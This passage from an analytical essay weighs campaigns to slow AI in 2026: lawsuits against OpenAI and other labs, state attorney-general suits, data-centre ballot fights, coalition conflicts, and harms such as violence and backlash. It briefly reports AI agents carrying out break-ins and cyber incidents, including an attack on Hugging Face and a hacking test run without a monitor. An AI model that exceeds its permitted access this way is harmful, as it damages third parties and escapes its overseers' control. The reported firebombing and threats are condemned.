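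The evidence varies in quality. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". A man in Hawaii who sued OpenAI in 2025 used the same remark, but conceded in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that Altman was probably joking. Anthropic's share-sale document is much better evidence, because companies can face penalties for misleading investors. In it, the company warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

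### Hurdles in court

To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News, the nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that a doctors' association could have standing because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. The argument is probably easier to make for Public Citizen, which works on many subjects, than for The Alliance for Secure AI, which would be working on AI anyway.

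Plaintiffs must also show that a judge may stop AI development, not only that AI is dangerous. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems substantial but the case for the injunction the nonprofits seek much harder to make. He objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it.

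OpenAI raised another defence in the Hawaii case, whose plaintiff wanted to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company proved it had adequate safeguards. It argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The defendants in San Francisco could make a similar argument under California law. A judge might be glad to accept it, because the requested order would affect one of the largest industries in the country and Congress already has a bill on the subject.

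If a judge found the break-ins unlawful, a much narrower order, such as one to isolate tests from the internet and let outsiders check, seems far more likely than a freeze. Even a case that wins no order might reach the stage at which plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which could help every other campaign. It could also be dismissed early and set the bad precedent that Ellen feared. Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant by 13 November.

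Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The same companies also face a suit for going too fast. If the suit over the alleged agreement succeeds, promising a conditional pause would become riskier for companies, unless a government arranges the pause.

### Florida, California and eight other states

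Unlike the nonprofits, state attorneys general have investigators and can issue subpoenas, and California's doesn't have to show that his office lost money.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state claims that the company launched ChatGPT deceptively and ignored safety warnings, which led to harms including mass shootings, self-harm and addiction, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* (2026). In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The judge had not ruled by mid-November.

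OpenAI responded to the motion by pointing out that it had paused training its most capable models. Florida deserves little credit for the pause, because OpenAI attributed it to a research model's internet access. The company also told Hindustan Times that states should make rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. This position is convenient for a defendant, but a limit on OpenAI alone would help its rivals, who have had break-ins of their own.

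On 14 October eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

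That last demand goes well beyond the injuries. A judge could punish OpenAI for what a chatbot told a teenager without seeing any connection to self-improving models. If a court did grant the demand, someone would have to decide what counts as aligned. However, with eight cases, the states have eight chances to persuade a judge, and OpenAI may accept some limits in a settlement to avoid the trials.

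California's suit of 16 November fits its evidence more closely. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, as the nonprofits do, but concentrates on the attack on Hugging Face and at least 80 cyber incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material. The nonprofits could learn a good deal about their own chances from an early ruling on whether such an attack is a public nuisance.

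### Refusing data centres

Opponents of data centres have won far more often than the people suing AI companies. On 3 November 2026, CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) cites a Tom's Hardware count of roughly 45 measures, with about 33 restrictive ones passing. The counts may differ because trackers define data-centre measures differently, but both show a heavy defeat for the industry.

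Landes writes that voters mainly objected to higher utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Other opponents mentioned water use and air pollution. The vote was therefore not against frontier AI itself, and companies can meet many of these objections without computing any less. Several have already signed a White House pledge on power supply and infrastructure costs. A company that pays for its own power station and builds it a few miles further from the nearest houses may win the next vote.

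Refusals reduce total computing only if they leave too few good sites. Suppose a company wants to build ten data centres and has 40 suitable sites. If voters block 20 of them, the company can still build all ten, perhaps later and at greater cost. If voters block 35, it can build only five. The numbers in this example are invented, but the 33 actual local restrictions, in a country with more than 3,000 counties, look more like the first case, unless most of the places with spare electricity refuse. If the company can't get enough chips anyway, losing a site only changes where the chips go.

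Even a real shortage might not slow frontier training much at first, because a company could give training priority over serving users. Some projects would also move abroad. That could make a halt harder to verify than if the projects had not been refused, since inspectors would have to find and visit more sites in more countries. The national moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March would at least prevent companies from moving to another state.

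The best way to measure whether these refusals slow AI development would be to track every project that voters or councils reject and record whether the company builds it elsewhere, how large it is, and how much later it opens. Until someone does this, campaigners should treat the ballot results as evidence of political strength, not of slower AI development.

### What a broad alliance gains

PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the London march of February 2026 to bring these complaints together. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, had started Pull the Plug a few months earlier. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend, supported the march. Transformer reported that speakers discussed extinction, autonomous weapons and the power of technology companies, and that illustrators in the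 crowd talked about losing their work. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the marchers that they disagreed about many things but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

The alliance reached people a safety group would have struggled to find alone. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had dominated AI news that week, but the marchers Transformer asked about it hadn't been following it. Each group also brings something the others lack. Authors have legal claims, residents have votes on planning, Extinction Rebellion's veterans know how to run a campaign, and safety groups have contacts inside the companies.

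The plaintiffs in the November suit have a stronger reason to work together than a shared opponent. In Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative says the protections her group has spent years fighting for won't be enough if companies build AI they can't control. By this reasoning, even a group that cares only about children has a reason to support a halt.

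### Where the demands conflict

Most of the allies would accept something much less than a halt. The answers here are rough judgements about typical members:

| Group | What might satisfy it | Would larger training runs stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and artists | Payment and a right to refuse | No |
| Child-safety groups | Safer products for minors | No |
| Neighbours of data centres | A different site or lower bills | No |
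| Workers | Limits on replacing staff | Probably not |
| Pull the Plug | Citizens' assemblies with binding powers | Only if the assemblies chose it |
| PauseAI | An enforced worldwide halt | Yes |

The AI companies can therefore break up an alliance by settling with its members one at a time. Licensing is the clearest example, because some artists who receive a share of AI revenue will lose money if development stops. Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund wants a freeze until Americans have "a say and a stake" in AI's future, but people with a stake may want AI to grow.

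Pull the Plug's demand for an assembly of ordinary citizens creates a different problem for PauseAI. The assembly might hear the evidence and decide that AI development should continue, perhaps for the sake of new medicines. PauseAI wants democratic control as well as safety, so it would have to either accept the decision or explain why the public's consent isn't enough.

Some allies fear opposite outcomes. Three days before the nonprofits sued, activists from Climate Defenders and two other groups protested in New York against Anthropic's share sale, and police arrested five people who blocked an entrance. Tom's Guide reports that the protesters' concern was financial. One protester, Jonathan Westin, feared that the AI industry could crash the global economy. A sudden court order to freeze development might cause the fall in share prices that worries him. Some supporters of a pause, however,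 would welcome a crash because it would leave less money for training.

Cooperation can still be useful. PauseAI and a residents' group can oppose the same data centre for different reasons, and both get what they want if nobody builds it. Their alliance will probably end if the company offers the residents cheaper electricity. Safety campaigners who pay for other people's lawsuits could ask beforehand what settlement the plaintiffs would accept, and choose cases in which the likely remedy restricts training itself. For this purpose, an author who wants a model withdrawn is a better partner than one who wants $3,000 a book.

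## How campaigns can cause harm

Lawsuits and other kinds of campaign can do damage even if they come nowhere near achieving a halt. A badly prepared lawsuit, for example, can set a precedent that blocks better ones. The side effects of a halt, such as a compute overhang, a lost lead or new enforcement powers, arise only if campaigners win. The damage from the campaign itself is the D in the expected-value comparison, and it is easy to leave out because campaigners seldom look for it.

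This table ranks the main harms by the strength of the evidence that campaigners have caused them. The ranking is a rough judgement and does not reflect how large each harm is.

| Harm | Has it happened? | Did campaigners cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings draw people into the race | Yes | Partly, according to Sam Altman |
| Threats and violence | Yes | One alleged threat came from a group's co-founder, but no group is known to have organised an attack |
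| Political backlash | Yes | Efforts to regulate AI did, while calls for a halt probably added little |
| Lost credibility | The errors have, but nobody has measured the loss | Probably to some extent |
| Weak rules that look like safety | In part | Unclear |
| Lost influence inside AI companies | Little sign of it | Unclear |

### Warnings that feed the race

Someone who learns that superintelligence could destroy the world may decide to build it before anyone less careful does. This seems to be part of how OpenAI began. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the danger to a wide audience, and Sam Altman recommended it early the next year. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December. In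 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Grace noted in 2022 that many people from AI safety had gone to work on making AI more capable, and that some were running AI companies.

Altman may have been teasing a critic in 2023, but his email to Musk supports the same account. This evidence of a campaign's effects is also unusual because it comes from the person who made the decision. It is much less clear how much difference the warnings made. Google already owned DeepMind by 2015, and neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012. A race would probably have started without the warnings, perhaps a few years later and between different companies.

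Grace also guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs of the danger would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, but their companies kept training larger models. Believing in the danger evidently isn't enough to make leaders slow down when they also believe that rivals will continue.

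Warning governments about AI's power is riskier than warning companies, which already know that AI is valuable. A minister who hears that superintelligence could overpower any state might want a ban, or might want a national project to build it first. Campaigners can reduce this risk by stressing that nobody, including whoever builds it, knows how to control such a system. ControlAI could also ask politicians after each briefing whether they would prefer a ban or a national project. If many chose the project, the briefings would be doing harm.

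### Threats and violence

People who believe that everyone will soon die, and that lawful protest is failing, may decide that violence is justified. Stop AI faced this possibility in its own leadership. In late 2025 a new leader, Matthew Hall, was moving the group away from slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All". According to Morgan (2026), the co-founder Sam Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the change, stormed out of a planning meeting that November.

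Stop AI then announced that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money. It said his statements renouncing nonviolence had made the victim fear that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group expelled him and warned the police and the companies. On 21 November OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner had disappeared by then and was still missing in April 2026.

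Two attacks took place in the United States that month. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. Police had arrested nobody by October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

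Prosecutors allege that on 10 April, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. In his writings, Moreno-Gama had warned of "impending extinction". AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that his lawyer blames a mental health crisis and says Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI's dangers.

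Moreno-Gama had been in contact with two campaigns but belonged to neither. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, and that moderators warned him about one of them. He attended no events and had no role. On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told it would, and stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack. Exame reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, studied both April attacks and classed them as terrorism, but found no connection between the attackers and no organisation coordinating them.

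Other incidents are harder to interpret. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that protesters had wrecked a laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres. But some threats have nothing to do with a movement. *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (AFP, 2026) describes a man who was annoyed by Claude's answers and told it, apparently as a joke, that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters.

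### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, thinks that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" was out of control, according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*. But PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely because they give frightened people something useful to do and someone to restrain them.

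Neither claim has much evidence. Moreno-Gama's writings fit Weiss-Blatt's account, but a great many people have heard the same warnings, including from AI company leaders, without attacking anyone. His case doesn't support PauseAI's argument either, since he had found two groups that offered peaceful ways to act. Nobody can count how many people such groups have talked out of violence.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also blamed irresponsible criticism. Some of the company's technical staff disagreed in public, and one objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", according to The News' *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*.

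The damage to peaceful campaigners is easier to see. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that US law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible national security threat. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), which sets out a framework by the political-violence scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, argues that treating such opposition as a security problem is likely to increase violence, because people turn to violence when they see tangible harm and no legitimate way to stop it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, gives a similar warning in *A Silent Escalation* (2026).

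Duffy (2026) reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that some people online called Altman's attacker a hero. The experiments on radical flanks tested nothing like an attempt to kill someone, so they are not evidence that such violence helps moderates.

Campaigns can take sensible precautions against violence. PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence and turns away protest signs with images such as blood. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its newly hired public engagement director, after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk, Transformer reported. Groups should also report members who seem dangerous, as Stop AI did with its co-founder, and preserve their own records. A PauseAI moderator began deleting Moreno-Gama's messages as a matter of routine before colleagues realised that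 investigators might need them.

### Political backlash

A campaign that looks likely to succeed gives the other side a reason to spend money. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, describes its model as a crypto-industry group that spends heavily to punish unfriendly candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these figures for the 2026 elections:

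| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The success rates, 85% and 59%, are a poor measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Both networks spent the most on the race of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and was running for Congress. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on his race, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost, and other legislators may conclude that regulating AI is bad for their careers, though Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws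 in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

As the public turned against AI, the industry's network became more cautious. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to opposition from both parties, and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Their biggest general-election bet was the South Carolina Senate race, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network spent more than $4.1 million there on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. In September, Greg Brockman of OpenAI had backed out of a further $25 million donation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

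Campaigns for a halt probably did little to provoke this spending. Leading the Future began a year before Sanders and Casar proposed their ban, and its main target had written a state law that didn't stop anyone from training a model. The industry would fight modest rules too, so campaigners would avoid little of its opposition by asking for less than a halt.

Campaigners have more reason to worry about the split between the parties. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, both mostly to Republicans. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas alone. Democrats campaigned against the technology companies and won, but a national swing helped them everywhere, so nobody knows how many seats they won because of AI.

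Voters haven't divided in the same way. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, reports that the pollster David Shor found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even after voters heard about the risk from China. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, and voters often follow their party on issues they care less about. In the late 1990s, similar shares of Republicans and Democrats thought global warming had begun, but by 2008 the gap was more than 30 points. If something similar happened with AI, the Sanders bill would have little chance of winning the Republican votes it needs.

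A project can choose its own allies, even though it can't control whom Andreessen pays. For most new groups, support from a single Republican senator would now help more than support from several more Democrats. A project could therefore look for a Republican sponsor before announcing a bill, and invite speakers whom conservatives already trust. It could also ask the same poll question every few months to see whether the gap between the parties is growing.

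### Lost credibility

Campaigners need people to believe their predictions, so a false number can seriously damage their credibility. Stop AI's 99% and PauseAI's 86% are the clearest examples so far. PauseAI made a smaller mistake in its statement on the Altman attack, writing that most people already agree that advanced AI development should be paused. Some polls support this, but Politico's, which also mentioned the benefits of continuing, does not. Readers who check the claim may doubt the rest of the statement.

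Campaigns risk more of their credibility when they attach dates to their predictions. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and opponents of environmental rules still quote the failed prediction. People will remember repeated claims that AI could kill everyone by 2030 if that year passes without a disaster. A successful halt would cause the same problem, because people would be unable to tell whether it had prevented a disaster or none had been coming.

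Some evidence from other fields suggests that false alarms make people less careful. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false warnings. Nobody has measured a similar effect for AI. Public concern has grown since 2023 despite the exaggerations, so any loss of trust has had less effect than events have.

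Bad arguments may also harm the campaigners' own thinking. One reviewer, who had been hesitant about slowing AI, called Grace's essay among the most important of 2022. Slowing AI later became a common goal, but the reviewer thought that efforts to do so had become much more rhetorical. The reviewer argued that technological progress has done so much for humanity that stopping a technology requires an unusually strong case, and that complaints about jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional relationships would count against much new technology. The reviewer was tempted to use these complaints anyway, because they win allies, and feared that it was already too late for a sane discussion of the downsides.

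This is one person's impression, but the broad alliances of 2026 make the temptation stronger. An author who wants payment can make the copyright argument honestly, but a safety campaigner who makes it only because it is popular misleads people about the reason for the campaign. Groups can avoid this by saying which harm each demand is meant to prevent, giving ranges instead of single figures, and correcting mistakes where the original readers will see them.

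### Weak rules that look like safety

Politicians under pressure may pass a rule that changes very little but leads the public to assume that somebody has dealt with the problem. Grace considered the related objection that ignorant regulators would make the wrong rules. She replied that slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it work well, and clumsy rules slow many industries by accident.

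Her reply works for rules that place a real burden on companies. But a rule that only makes companies publish a document hardly slows them, and a poorly designed rule can slow the wrong work. The Sanders bill, for example, might block safety repairs to released models.

A proposal can get weaker before it becomes law, as one did in California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed Wiener's bill to make developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models. A year later he signed a weaker bill, also by Wiener. The resulting law mainly makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it didn't prevent the break-ins of 2026.

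The weaker law didn't make campaigners or politicians lose interest either. Within 14 months, California had sued OpenAI and members of Congress had proposed a ban. This is some evidence that weak rules don't satisfy the demand for strong ones, although the break-ins would have revived interest whatever the law said. Opponents can also use the danger of false reassurance as an excuse to pass nothing, as Newsom's veto shows. A project can protect itself by deciding in advance which amendments would make it withdraw support. It could ask, for example, whether the amended rule would have stopped OpenAI from running its July hacking test without a monitor.

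### Lost influence inside companies

Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that attempts to slow research through regulation would fail because nearly everyone likes scientific progress and the jobs and cures it brings. He also expected such attempts to make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Safety researchers would then lose the chance to influence how companies build AI.

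Some people call such campaigning "defection", as if it betrayed a friendship between safety researchers and developers. Grace rejects the word because most developers don't want to destroy the world, and many agree that the risk is serious, so asking for caution helps them get what they want. She also argues that campaigns don't violate developers' rights, since developers have no right to endanger everyone else. She adds that talk of betrayal can itself create hostility, just as someone who describes every evening with friends as "cheating on my partner" can make the partner start to feel hurt.

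Grace concedes that developers might still respond badly, but thinks people should describe this honestly as "we might get punished". This addresses the fairness of such a response better than its practical effects, because a safety researcher who is unfairly denied access to a company's models still can't use them. She also points out that many people outside AI safety have a stake in the issue and could campaign without risking a relationship with developers.

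Byrnes's prediction has held up poorly so far. Most Americans want AI slowed down, and AI workers signed "Pacing the Frontier" despite years of protests outside their offices. One Google employee, Robert O'Callahan, resigned because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. But thezvi writes that cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission keep current employees from discussing extinction risk in public, especially at Anthropic. Outsiders therefore might not know if companies have quietly stopped listening to safety staff because of the protests.

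Keeping researchers and protesters in separate organisations can limit this risk. Researchers who depend on a company's cooperation don't have to join a protest group, which has no need to claim to speak for them. Companies would then have less reason to punish researchers for what protesters do.

### When any group can act alone

A project can avoid all these mistakes and still be harmed by another group's. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called one version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several well-meaning groups can take an action without the others' agreement. Suppose five groups estimate the value of a risky publicity stunt at −6, −4, −3, −1 and +1. The average is −2.6, but the stunt still happens because the most optimistic group can decide for everyone.

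More groups make this worse. If a stunt would in fact do harm, and each group independently has a 1 in 6 chance of wrongly thinking it would help, the chance that at least one of n groups goes ahead is

1 − (5/6)^n

The chance is 17% with one group, 60% with five and 84% with ten. If five groups voted and followed the majority, it would fall to under 4%. Real groups read the same essays and share many of the same mistakes, so both the danger of acting separately and the benefit of voting are smaller than in this calculation. The same arithmetic applies to AI companies that each decide alone whether a model is safe to release, which is a good argument for rules that bind all of them.

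One group's refusal to hold illegal protests may do little to prevent them. PauseAI's ban on such protests led Kirchner and Reichstadter to organise their own as Stop AI, and PauseAI later had to explain to reporters that the two groups were separate.

Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem. If a lawsuit would help, and each of five groups has a 1 in 6 chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that all five approve is only 40%. Majority votes are better, but they make sense only for actions that are hard to undo and affect other groups, such as a test case that could set a precedent, and not for actions like writing to a politician. Before a risky step, a group can at least ask the people most likely to object, and find out whether others have already considered and rejected the idea.
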